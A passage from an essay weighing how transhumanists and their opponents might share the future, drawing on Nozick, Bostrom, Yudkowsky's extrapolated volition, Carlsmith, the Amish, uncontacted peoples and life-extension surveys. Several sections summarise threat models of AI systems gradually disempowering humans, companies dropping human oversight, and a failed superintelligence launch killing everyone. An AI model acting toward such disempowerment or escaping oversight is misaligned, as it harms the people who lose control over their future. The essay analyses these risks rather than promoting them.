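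The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worked out a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a chain of islands with plenty of empty land, where any group can found a society on its own principles under a common government called UniGov. Alexander gives UniGov more to do than make every society respect the right of exit, which is the very narrow mandate described in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a commentary on the essay. UniGov also prevents wars, deals with pollution that crosses borders, stops societies from broadcasting ideas to an island that doesn't want to hear them, and gives free passage to anyone who asks to leave. Every child has to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other islands and how to reach them.

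Martin would welcome the rule about broadcasts but dread the teacher, an official he couldn't dismiss, who would tell his daughter that people on the next island live for centuries. But without the class, her right to leave would be worth little, because she wouldn't know about the other islands she could choose.

Leaving is also unusually tempting here. Someone who leaves a commune at 40 may lose her share of the farm, whereas leaving Martin's town at 84 may add several hundred years to a person's life. The town has to let people leave just when they have the most to gain by it. If most old people do leave, the young will grow up seeing that hardly anyone believed in the town's rule to the end. Whether real communities such as the Amish can withstand this pressure is an empirical question.

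The common protector raises a further difficulty, because it has to be stronger than any community it restrains. If the people on Helen's island become far more capable than ordinary humans, a government of ordinary humans couldn't stop them from taking Martin's island. The protector would itself have to be posthuman or a superintelligence, so Martin's way of life would depend on something he thinks nobody should have made.

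### Shares of a much larger economy

A settlement could also divide wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what people with very different politics should all want more of if superintelligence were coming. They expect it to make the world extremely rich. If the economy grew to 50 or 75 times its 2017 size, five per cent of output could give every person $40,000 a year as well as excellent health care. In a society that rich, it might not matter much whether the powerful gave away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, as long as they gave something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

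Their wording affects who would benefit. They want to satisfy "resource-satiable" values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy more or less fully. When they explain the idea, they describe values that have a little support and "no direct opposition", and that compete with other values only for resources. In their list of aims, the condition becomes "little objection aside from cost-based considerations". Martin's town might meet the second condition but not the first, because some transhumanists would object to children there growing up to die of old age, however few resources the town used. A worldwide ban on Helen's treatment would meet neither condition.

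Another of their aims is "continuity", which means that the transition should be orderly enough for people to make agreements and rely on them, and that wealth and power should not needlessly become concentrated or change hands. This has nothing to do with preserving human nature, though the word may sound like a promise to bioconservatives. A world could have all the continuity they ask for while everyone in it became posthuman. Martin should still want it, because people who keep their property and legal rights have something to bargain with.

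Bostrom and colleagues also argue that everyone exposed to the risk of superintelligence should share in the benefits, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. It is harder to compensate someone who doesn't want what the technology produces. Martin, for example, doesn't want life extension, so he would need land, legal protection, or something else that he values.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful that abundance would reduce conflict. In talks and in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a "Paretotopia", a future that people with very different aims would all greatly prefer to the present. The name recalls the Pareto principle in Sen's paradox, since everyone would prefer the change. Suppose a group owns half of everything and technology multiplies the total by a thousand. If the group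 keeps its half, it becomes a thousand times richer. Seizing the other half would only double that, which most people would think a poor reason to risk a war in which they might lose everything.

This reasoning is weaker for people whose values are never close to being satisfied. A transhumanist who wants there to be as many flourishing minds as possible may think that twice the resources would be twice as good. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered such values in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubted that most people would come to agree on what is good and act on it, but thought that groups who disagreed might still get much of what they wanted through trade. People who want to keep the Earth wild, for instance, could make a deal with people who want to settle distant galaxies, because they want different places. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned that a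 deal becomes unlikely if one group already holds all the power. They also warned that threats could destroy much of the value, since a group that knows what another dreads can demand concessions for not doing it.

### A split and a gamble

The following figures are invented to show how a split can be better for both sides than a contest. Suppose that 1 per cent of all resources would fully satisfy the opponents of transhumanism by giving them a secure homeland. Suppose also that transhumanists value resources in proportion to the amount, so half of everything is worth half as much to them as all of it. Each side scores 1 if it gets everything it wants and 0 if it gets nothing.

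A gamble on total control with an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 to each side. A split that gives the opponents 1 per cent and the transhumanists 99 per cent is worth 1 to the opponents and 0.99 to the transhumanists. The transhumanists would prefer the gamble only if they were more than 99 per cent sure of winning.

Now suppose the opponents want there to be no posthumans anywhere. They score 1 if there are none and 0 if there are any.

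| Arrangement | Opponents who want a homeland | Opponents who want no posthumans anywhere | Transhumanists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split of 1 and 99 per cent | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Even gamble for total control | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising the second group's share doesn't help, because even if they had 99 per cent of the universe, there would still be posthumans in the rest. On these figures, they would rather gamble than accept any split.

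Nozick expected this, and distinguished people who want their ideal community to exist, people who also hope to persuade everyone to join it, and people who would force everyone into it. He thought the first two groups could support his framework but the third could not. He added that it is impossible to satisfy everybody if some people are satisfied only when others are not.

People of the third kind, who refuse any split, are not necessarily fanatics. In 1820 the United States Congress drew a line across its western territories and banned slavery north of it, except in Missouri. An abolitionist who thought slavery wrong everywhere was not content with the northern share and would not have accepted 99 per cent, and he was right. So we can't tell whether a refusal to split is unreasonable without asking whether the moral claim behind it is true, which is the question that dividing the future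 was supposed to let us avoid. Some transhumanists might refuse too, if they think it wrong to let anyone's child die of old age when a treatment exists.

Many opponents are probably somewhere between the two columns. Some would mind posthumans less if there were fewer of them or if they were far away. Lichdar would refuse a world without biological life, but might accept one in which biological people kept a large and lasting share. A settlement could also restrict what transhumanists do with their share, for example by forbidding them to create minds that suffer. Transhumanists might give up little by accepting such a restriction, and their opponents might value it more than extra territory.

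### What humanity would want if it knew more

Dividing the future between ways of life relies on the wishes each side has now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should instead act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

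Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition". In his proposal, a superintelligence would extrapolate everyone's volition, including on moral questions people have not yet thought to ask, and act where the results agreed.

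The process includes opponents of transhumanism from the start because it begins with everyone now alive, and the programmers' wishes count for no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky defends this by imagining that members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and honestly want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless. He could advise them to distrust their present opinions and consult what all humanity would want if better informed, but then he would have to do the same. Martin and Helen could give each other the same advice.

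He considered letting each person's extrapolated wishes govern only that person's life, which would be closer to Nozick's framework. He rejected this as a starting point because it can't be undone. People who begin separately have no way to revise the rules between them, whereas a collective process still lets them choose to live separately. So humanity's extrapolated wishes might lead to an archipelago or to something quite different.

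Yudkowsky wrote that it should be easier to prevent agreement than to create it. The superintelligence would need little consensus to rule out a particular future, and much more to steer towards one. He didn't intend a simple majority vote. If 60 per cent of humanity weakly and confusedly wanted something, a strong, clear objection from 10 per cent might stop it. This seems to favour Martin, since a determined minority could block a posthuman world.

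But a couple of pages later in the same essay, Yudkowsky made these rules optional because he worried that demanding so much agreement would leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He now regarded them as features of a pleasant world that people might choose later, and would put them in the starting design only if they didn't get in the way of improving it. The earlier passage is therefore not a guarantee for opponents of transhumanism.

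Even if the rule had stayed, it isn't clear what would count as refraining. Martin would say that a superintelligence refrains if it leaves ageing alone. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity might choose a small set of background rules for everyone's life, and gave ageing and death as an example of a current rule he would like to reverse. Once people can choose such rules, keeping ageing and death is also a choice.

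The process could also override what Martin says now. His present decision counts for something, but the wishes of a wiser Martin may outweigh it. Yudkowsky thought that something about the future was guaranteed to horrify us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800, some of them because slavery was gone. One shocking possibility he listed, without recommending it, was that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not". He meant that we can't assume a future is bad because it would shock us today.

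Yudkowsky also refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the starting design. If he wrote ten, he said, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might therefore vote to take away the say of the other 20 per cent. As safeguards, the machine should stop if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, or if it found that people would not want a machine without a soul to predict them, an objection Martin might well make. A person Yudkowsky called the Last Judge might also look at the outcome before anything happened and switch the machine off. But Martin's objection would stop the process only if enough other people's extrapolated wishes agreed with his, or if the Last Judge shared it.

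Yudkowsky knew that claiming to know someone's real wishes is dangerous. He wrote that in ordinary life, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their decision should stand, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he calls himself strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He would let the machine go further than a friend because it could extrapolate a person's wishes far more accurately.

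Martin cares about more than accuracy, though. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that he would want the treatment after fifty years of study and conversation. A monk may avoid certain company because he knows it would change him, and he doesn't regard the man he would have become as a better judge of how he should live. Martin could say the same about the man who gave up his faith after fifty years. Fred's case is different because he would be glad to hear which box the diamond was in.

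Extrapolation therefore works best on disagreements that come from mistakes about facts. If Martin and Helen still want different things after learning everything relevant, there may be no coherent wish to act on. Yudkowsky says the superintelligence should then leave humanity's options open, but that may not be possible if both sides need a decision.

### Living beside values one doesn't share

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays prompted by AI. One essay adapts a standard example of a dangerous machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity for materials. Carlsmith replaces the machine with a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack them in their gardens. By ordinary liberal standards, their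 neighbours have nothing to complain about. Carlsmith calls a wish to stop them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what people do in a space that is properly theirs.

He thinks tolerance should involve more than leaving people alone. We should also, in his view, give some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and help them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. This would give transhumanists a reason to grant Martin his 1 per cent even if Martin cannot force them to.

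Tolerance also has limits. Nobody may torture a child, even in his own home. Any division of the future therefore needs a common rule about what people may do inside their own share, and Martin and Helen would disagree about what it should be. Martin may think that raising a child never to take the treatment is like raising her in his church, while Helen may think it is like refusing insulin to a sick child. Carlsmith concedes that liberalism is not a "neutral arbiter" of such questions and requires taking a stand on them.

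He then supposes that the paperclip enthusiasts work hard, trade fairly, and become the most powerful group in the world without breaking any laws. Everyone else keeps a secure and generous place to live, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from an invasion. If tolerance only requires people to obey the law and respect property, love, beauty and even consciousness could still disappear. To prevent this, people who care about those things need enough power to preserve them. Lichdar, who fears a world without biological love, might say that a promise of toleration is not enough.

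The other difficulty concerns future generations. C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and that the generation that mastered human nature would rule all later generations. In another essay in the series, Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's proposal would also give this influence to the people who happen to be alive at the time. A treaty that divided the galaxies between Martin's descendants and Helen's would do the same, since nearly everyone it affected would be born after it was signed.

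Carlsmith rejects Lewis's fear that shaping the future has to be tyranny. Creating a person who will love joy is different from seizing a person who loves paperclips and altering her brain. He also doesn't think it is always better to leave the future's values to chance and nature, which also gave us smallpox and dementia. But he thinks we should be far wiser and fairer than we are before making irrevocable choices. This suggests that later generations should be able to reopen a settlement between ways of life. Martin would have mixed feelings about that, because his great-grandchildren could escape terms he had accepted for them, but Helen's could decide that his people no longer needed their share.

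### Who writes the terms

Even when both sides had an equal chance of winning, which made the split look generous, the opponents might have had to accept less than 1 per cent. If their satisfaction rises steadily until they reach 1 per cent, half a per cent is worth 0.5 to them, the same as the gamble. A hard bargainer on the other side could therefore push them down to almost half a per cent.

Suppose the transhumanists would win 999 times in 1,000. They would rather gamble than give up more than 0.1 per cent of resources. That is only a tenth of what their opponents need, but the opponents should accept it if they care only about the outcome, because gambling would give them only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The stronger side can call this a voluntary agreement, and both sides would have gained.

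Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance often come from agents with roughly equal power finding a way to live together. If the difference in power becomes too great, only the stronger side's ethics protects the weaker, which is a reason to settle the terms early. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will create superintelligence, or when, so most people have reason to agree now to share the gains, as they might buy insurance. They also think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives.

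An early agreement must still hold after everyone learns who won. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, and the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. If Martin's share ever became valuable to Helen's descendants, they might likewise take it and offer him compensation.

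Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to secure a future that is at least slightly generous. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one overwhelmingly powerful actor could happen to be generous. Martin should much prefer the first, because under the second he would lose everything if that actor changed its mind.

Martin might also object to the way the bargain is framed. It treats the universe as a stock of resources to be divided according to how much each side needs, so people with modest wants get a small share and people with unlimited wants get the rest. A transhumanist can reply that Martin loses nothing if 1 per cent really does satisfy him. That is a fair reply to someone who only wants a homeland, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks most of the stars should be left as they are, because she never accepted that they should be divided.

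## Whether people who decline can be left alone

Letting each person decide and dividing the future both work only if people can opt out. Martin must be able to refuse the treatment, and Ruth must be able to keep something like the society she knows, whatever their neighbours do. Opting out could fail in four ways. People who decline may lose jobs, status and bargaining power to people who accept. The institutions and customs they relied on may disappear because everyone else has given them up. People who decline may survive only as long as stronger neighbours protect them. And some dangers, such as a failed launch of superintelligence, would kill them along with everyone else.

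### Competition

Suppose Ruth is an architect and applies for a job against a man of 150 who has the energy of a 20-year-old and more than a century of practice. Nobody has forced her to take the treatment, but she will lose to him and others like him for the rest of her career. If she has children to support, she may give in, and the clinic will count her as a willing customer.

A formal right to refuse an enhancement may not relieve the pressure to accept it. In the early 2000s the US Air Force offered amphetamines to pilots on long missions. Pilots could decline, but the consent form warned them that a commander might then consider them unfit to fly.

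Some of the pressure is also legitimate. If long-lived surgeons lose fewer patients, a hospital should hire them, and more patients would die under a law reserving half its posts for people like Ruth. The better remedy is to make people's security depend less on competing successfully. This wouldn't give Ruth back her career, but she could have an income that didn't come from her job and a home that richer people couldn't outbid her for. She would also need some political influence. New Zealand has reserved seats in its parliament for Māori since 1867, which guarantees them representation, though the other members can outvote them.

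AI could eventually do to Helen what the long-lived had done to Ruth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people to run. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national output has gone to workers, who spend it on what they want. If machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insists on close human supervision will lose business to one that doesn't. Governments that tax machines instead of citizens can ignore the citizens, much as some oil states already do.

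In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but lose their influence over what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford food or land even though the economy is booming. An income would protect Ruth in the first case, but in the second it would do so only if it rose as fast as the price of what she needs.

### The disappearance of a shared world

Ruth might have all the money she needs but no longer be able to do what she wanted with it. People who prefer to pay in cash rely on shops that accept it, and shops may stop accepting it when enough customers pay by card. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on culture. As more conversation, entertainment and friendship pass through AI systems, refusing to use them will cut people off from others. Parts of culture may become impossible to take part in without an AI, just as people already need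 lawyers to deal with the legal system.

Ruth can't keep the old customs going alone. She needs others to refuse with her, enough of them to fill a school, keep a shop open and marry one another. The Amish, Christian communities in North America that travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology, have managed this for generations, with their own schools and a German dialect they speak at home. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), their population grew from about 318,000 in 2017 to 421,200 in June 2026, and it doubles about every 20 years. In the past year they founded 43 settlements, and no existing settlement dissolved.

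Hardly any outsiders join the Amish. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. A typical couple therefore raises more than four Amish adults. Even if half of each generation left, they could still roughly keep up their numbers.

The Amish show that a community can keep most of its young people while living beside a richer society with more conveniences. But staying in Martin's town would mean giving up several hundred years of life, a much greater sacrifice than giving up a car. The Amish usually decide whether to join at around 20, while Martin's neighbours would have to decide again whenever they fell ill. Most Amish people also go to hospital when they need to. We can therefore infer little from the Amish about how many people would stay if staying meant dying early.

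The Amish have also needed exemptions from the law. In 1965 Congress excused self-employed Amish from Social Security, the public pension scheme, because the Amish believe their church should look after its old people. The exemption covers only religious groups that have existed since 1950 and provide for their own dependants, so a new town founded to escape life extension would not qualify.

Schooling led to a more serious dispute. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, and a county court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that another year or two of school would do little to prepare children for Amish life, and that high school might draw them away from it at a formative age. Justice William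 Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had not considered what the children wanted. He pointed out that only one of the three children had testified, and that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Joel Feinberg discussed the case in the paper where he proposed a child's right to an open future.

The ruling would help Martin less than it seems to. Burger stressed that missing high school did not harm the children's health, so a judge could follow him and still order treatment for Martin's daughter. The ruling would probably not help Ruth at all, since her reasons aren't religious. Burger wrote that if the Amish had merely rejected modern values, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the Constitution's protection of religion would not have covered them.

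A better exemption would include people who refuse for secular reasons and new communities. It would let Ruth's town run its own schools, as long as the children learned enough to live somewhere else. Some would then leave, and if too many did, the town would become too small to keep a school open. Keeping children ignorant to prevent this would protect Ruth's way of life by leaving them unable to live anywhere else.

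### Dependence on stronger neighbours

The Amish can live as they do because other Americans let them, and Congress could repeal their exemptions. Peoples who avoid contact with the outside world depend even more on their neighbours' restraint. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, estimates that at least 196 remain, most of them in the Amazon, and thinks half could vanish within ten years (Popular Science, *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036*). It says logging endangers about 65 per cent of them and mining more than 40 per cent. It also says half of a group may die within a year of first exposure to diseases such as influenza and measles. A campaigning group has a reason to choose alarming figures, but courts and governments have also documented the intrusions.

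In 1999 Ecuador set aside an area for the Tagaeri and Taromenane and permanently banned oil drilling, logging and mining there. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), the government didn't finish drawing the boundaries until 2007, when it added a ten-kilometre buffer zone. An oil company then claimed the right to explore just outside the buffer, despite evidence that isolated people were living there. Attackers from neighbouring peoples and elsewhere raided the isolated groups in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In the last raid they killed several people and carried off two sisters, aged about six and two. The state allowed the girls to be brought up apart, and at first left them with their attackers. International IDEA's *Ecuador declared responsible for rights violations against Indigenous Peoples in voluntary isolation*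 (2025) adds that oil drilling sites had multiplied inside the prohibited area.

In its first ruling on peoples in voluntary isolation, the Court held Ecuador responsible. It said governments must respect a people's choice to avoid contact and must stop others from undermining it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Precaution as Obligation?* (2025) describes the ruling as a departure because it treats precaution as a duty that a court can enforce. Ecuador must also ensure that new or renewed oil operations don't affect these peoples, according to Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples' Rights Strikes at Oil Industry*. But the ruling came 26 years after the ban, too late for the people who died in the raids.

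Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a group still wants to be left alone. On 16 November 2026 about 20 isolated Awá people approached a government post in north-eastern Brazil. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports that they apparently asked for yams and took them back into the forest. An Indigenous organisation quoted in Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026) said villagers had seen that the group had lost a marked amount of weight, especially the children and old people. Nobody knows why they came, but loggers, hunters and ranchers have been invading their land. The Brazilian government rightly warned that a brief meeting does not mean a people has given up its isolation. Similarly, if Martin's neighbours began accepting the treatment after someone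 had bought up the farmland around them, their acceptance would be poor evidence that they had changed their minds.

*Against Self-Isolation as a Human Right of Indigenous Peoples in Latin America* rejects a right to isolation and favours limited, controlled contact. This position has some merit, since people can't ask for a vaccine if they don't know that vaccines exist. But even careful visitors can bring the diseases that the vaccine would prevent. In a passage quoted by Environmental Health News' *Ecuador must expand protections for isolated Indigenous groups after court ruling*, the Court says that respecting isolated peoples' wish to avoid contact "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate."

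Martin would be better placed than the Awá in some ways, because he knows what he is refusing, can read a treaty, and can sue. The best remedy for his dependence is rights he can enforce in a court that his protector doesn't control. The Tagaeri and Taromenane had such a court because Ecuador is one state among many. If a single superintelligence or posthuman government protected Martin, no outside court could overrule it, and he could rely only on its goodwill.

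### Risks that fall on everyone

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached the people of Rongelap, another atoll, and a Japanese fishing boat that had stayed outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 men on the boat fell ill, and one of them died that September.

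A failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone, including the Awá, who have never heard of AI. A guarantee of land would then be worthless to Martin, and so would insurance, since nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. A planner can respect his refusal of life extension by leaving him untreated, but she has no equivalent way to respect his refusal of this risk. The only remedies are to make the launch safer or delay it, and to give those who would bear the risk some say in whether it happens.

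### Whether competition would leave anything human

So far, the threat to people who refuse new technology has come from those who accept it, but competition might also destroy much of what Helen values. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* begins with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, a strand of RNA, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. He then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer needed a protein coat, so those that lost the instructions for making one copied themselves faster and took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

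Sotala thinks that people resemble the original strand. We enjoy stories, friendship and having minds of our own partly because we have always needed such traits to compete. Technology might remove that need. Groups might join their minds and coordinate better than any set of individuals could. If people could upload their minds, employers might copy the most productive workers by the million and have no use for anyone who took time off to dance. In a scenario that Sotala takes from Bostrom, people hand over arithmetic, language and then personal decisions to unconscious programs, until no conscious experience remains. Anyone who refused a step would fall behind those who took it, even if everyone would have preferred that nobody took it.

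Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming uploading or joined minds. In the past, a culture that did terrible harm to its members tended to disappear, because it needed living people to continue. A culture that AI systems could spread by themselves would not have this limit. In *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, the writer does not object to mild enhancement as such but would avoid promoting the creation of posthumans, partly for fear that similar pressures would make posthumans less and less like us.

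Sotala's argument doesn't support his claim that such an outcome seems inevitable. Spiegelman gave his RNA strands everything they needed to copy themselves and selected only for speed. Human communities can make rules about how they compete, and they don't always need the newest technology to win. The Amish, for example, are growing quickly while refusing much of it. But they compete mainly by raising children, and large families would not protect them for long without the laws that stop stronger neighbours from taking their farms.

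*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises slower scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI would keep progressing without interruption while people lost power. If mass unemployment or political turmoil interrupted that progress, people might have time to respond, though the interruption itself could do great damage.

Rules that limit competition would protect both Martin and Helen. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate to support people and subsidise human work. They acknowledge that these measures are weak, because people gain more by evading a rule the more it costs to follow, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind others. Bostrom has suggested a "singleton", a single authority at the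 highest level that could control how competition shapes the future. Sotala doubts that this would work. If it did, Martin would again depend on the goodwill of a single protector.

### Whether abundance makes protection cheap

An optimist might reply that a rich enough society could protect people like Martin at almost no cost. One commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* proposes devoting much of the universe's matter to whatever impartial reasoning recommends and keeping another part for the interests of human beings. Bostrom and colleagues forecast that the world economy might grow to 50 times its 2017 size, or about $4,000 trillion a year. Giving every Amish person now alive $40,000 a year would then cost about $17 billion, or roughly one dollar in every 240,000.

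Money may not be enough to buy what people need, though. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive even as the economy grew. Martin should therefore ask for land and a supply of energy, and for a rule that nobody may buy them from his town. But others will have more to gain by breaking that rule as his land becomes more valuable to them.

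Ecuador has already tested whether rich countries will pay for cheap protection. In 2007 it offered to leave a large oil field undrilled under the Yasuní rainforest, where isolated peoples live, if other countries gave it about $3.6 billion. That was half of what it expected the oil to earn, and less than 0.01% of the world's annual economic output. By 2013 Ecuador had received about $13 million, and its president abandoned the plan. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to keep the field's oil in the ground, although their country is much poorer than those that had declined to pay.

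Abundance should make people more willing to be generous, since they give up less. But a logging company may profit from entering a reserve even when its country could easily do without the timber. The optimist's case depends on someone stopping the company, and greater wealth doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### Whether transhumanists could be left alone

Suppose the opponents win instead, and a worldwide ban comes into force before Helen can have her treatment. Martin keeps the society he knows, and Helen dies at 85. The transhumanists could at least try to compensate Martin if they won, but the opponents can't compensate Helen once she is dead, and paying her children wouldn't change that. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year. No treatment would save them all, and some would refuse it, but a ten-year ban might still deprive hundreds of millions of people of a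 longer life they wanted.

Martin might answer that old age kills Helen, not the ban. This is fair if nobody has developed a treatment yet, because the ban then takes away only the chance of one. It is much less convincing if the treatment exists and a doctor is willing to provide it. Blocking the treatment would then be like stopping a lifeguard from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer, which would make a person partly to blame for the death.

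Martin has a better answer in the case of superintelligence, because people who die in a failed launch can't be compensated either. Even if the launch succeeded, he might lose things that no payment could restore, such as having neighbours who expect to grow old.

Opponents could leave Helen some way out of a ban on life extension. In 1992, when Ireland's constitution prohibited nearly all abortions, voters amended it to protect women's freedom to travel abroad for one. A country that banned Helen's treatment could similarly let her have it elsewhere and come home. It could also let the ban expire unless the legislature renewed it, so that each renewal needed a fresh defence. Or it could allow cryonics, though its value to Helen would be uncertain because nobody has revived a frozen person. Opponents who think long life is wrong everywhere would object to letting her travel, for the same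 reason they would reject any division of the future.

A ban on launching superintelligence can't include an exemption of this kind, since a launch in one country would endanger people in all the others. But opponents could forbid the launch and still let scientists study ageing by ordinary means, or even pay them to do so. Helen would keep some hope of a longer life, and Martin would not face the risk of a launch. The arrangement would work best for the young. If ordinary research took 40 years to find a treatment that a superintelligence might have found in five, a woman who was 80 when the ban began would almost certainly die before it was found.

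## What people say they want, and whether it lasts

Surveys give some idea of how many people reject transhumanism, but their results depend heavily on the question. Respondents may say that they don't want a technology for themselves, that it would be bad for society, or that the law should forbid it. Journalists and campaigners often quote a figure for one of these views as if it were a figure for another.

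### Living to 120

The best-known survey on life extension is Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013). In March and April 2013, interviewers telephoned 2,012 adults across the United States. They said that some people expect new treatments to slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, and asked whether respondents would want these treatments. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes.

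Many of these were first reactions, since 54 per cent had heard nothing about the idea before the call. Earlier in the interview, respondents had answered "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time, and only 9 per cent named an age above 100. So more than a third of people say yes when offered the chance to live to 120, though hardly anybody names an age that high unprompted.

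Pew's interviewers mentioned slower ageing but not good health, and some respondents may have pictured 40 years in a nursing home. Donner and colleagues tested this in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), an online survey of 1,000 people. About 57 per cent wanted to live to 120 or longer without a guarantee of good health, and about 74 per cent did with one. Fear of frailty explains some of the reluctance, though about a quarter still chose a shorter life. The lower figure is still well above Pew's 38 per cent, so the sample or the form of the question seems to matter as much as the promise of health. Two of the researchers have founded companies that work on ageing.

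Two other studies fall between these results. Dragojlovic (2013) surveyed 1,231 Canadians online, and 59 per cent wanted to live to 120 if science made it possible. The rest of the questionnaire was about stem cells and regenerative medicine, which may have made them more hopeful. Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked about 900 American adults whether they would take a treatment to live forever. A third said yes, 42 per cent said no and a quarter were unsure. Pew's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, and 6 per cent did, so some of the refusals Pew recorded probably came from people with no settled view.

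Between a quarter and a little over half of these North Americans would turn down a much longer life, depending on the question. That is far more than a fringe, but we can infer little from these figures about people in Nigeria or Japan.

The refusers also seem to underestimate their own numbers. Most of Pew Research Center's respondents didn't want the treatments, but 68 per cent thought most people would. If Ruth believes nearly everyone else will accept the treatments, she may give in sooner than if she knew how many people felt as she does.

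Belief in God and attendance at religious services had little or no connection with people's views on life extension. Among Americans with no religious affiliation, 51 per cent thought life extension would be bad for society, the same share as in the whole sample.

### From "not for me" to "not for anyone"

That 51 per cent compares with 41 per cent who thought longer lives would be good for society. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that only wealthy people would get the treatments, that longer lives would strain natural resources, and that scientists would offer the treatments before fully understanding their effects. Fifty-eight per cent thought the treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural". So worries that an atheist could share were at least as common as objections like Martin's.

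Yet 79 per cent agreed that everyone should be able to get the treatments if they want them. Since 51 per cent thought the treatments would be bad for society, at least 30 per cent must have held both views. Some of the 79 per cent might still support a ban. The statement came in a list with one about access for the wealthy, so they may have taken it to mean that *if* anyone gets the treatments, the poor should too. Even so, we can't infer that the 51 per cent want to forbid life extension.

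In 2016 Pew asked Americans about a chip implanted in the brain that would give a healthy person much better cognitive abilities. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 66 per cent would not want one and 32 per cent would. UPI (2016) reports that 69 per cent of the 4,726 adults surveyed were worried about the chips and 34 per cent were enthusiastic. The last two figures add up to more than 100, so some people were both.

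Pew Research Center asked again in 2021 and published the results the following year in *AI and Human Enhancement*. This time it described the chip as letting people process information far more quickly and accurately. Seventy-eight per cent would not want it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Does "the Public" Think About Heritable Genome Editing* points out that this figure combines "definitely" and "probably" not. Fifty-six per cent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent said it would be a good one and 31 per cent weren't sure. Opposition may have grown since 2016, but Pew had changed its description of the chip, so the two figures don't reliably show a trend.

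In *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, Vanian (2022) reported on this survey of 10,260 adults and wrote that six in ten Americans would consider an implant they could turn on and off. But 59 per cent had said only that such a switch would make implants *more acceptable*. Someone who finds implants appalling could agree with that and still never want one.

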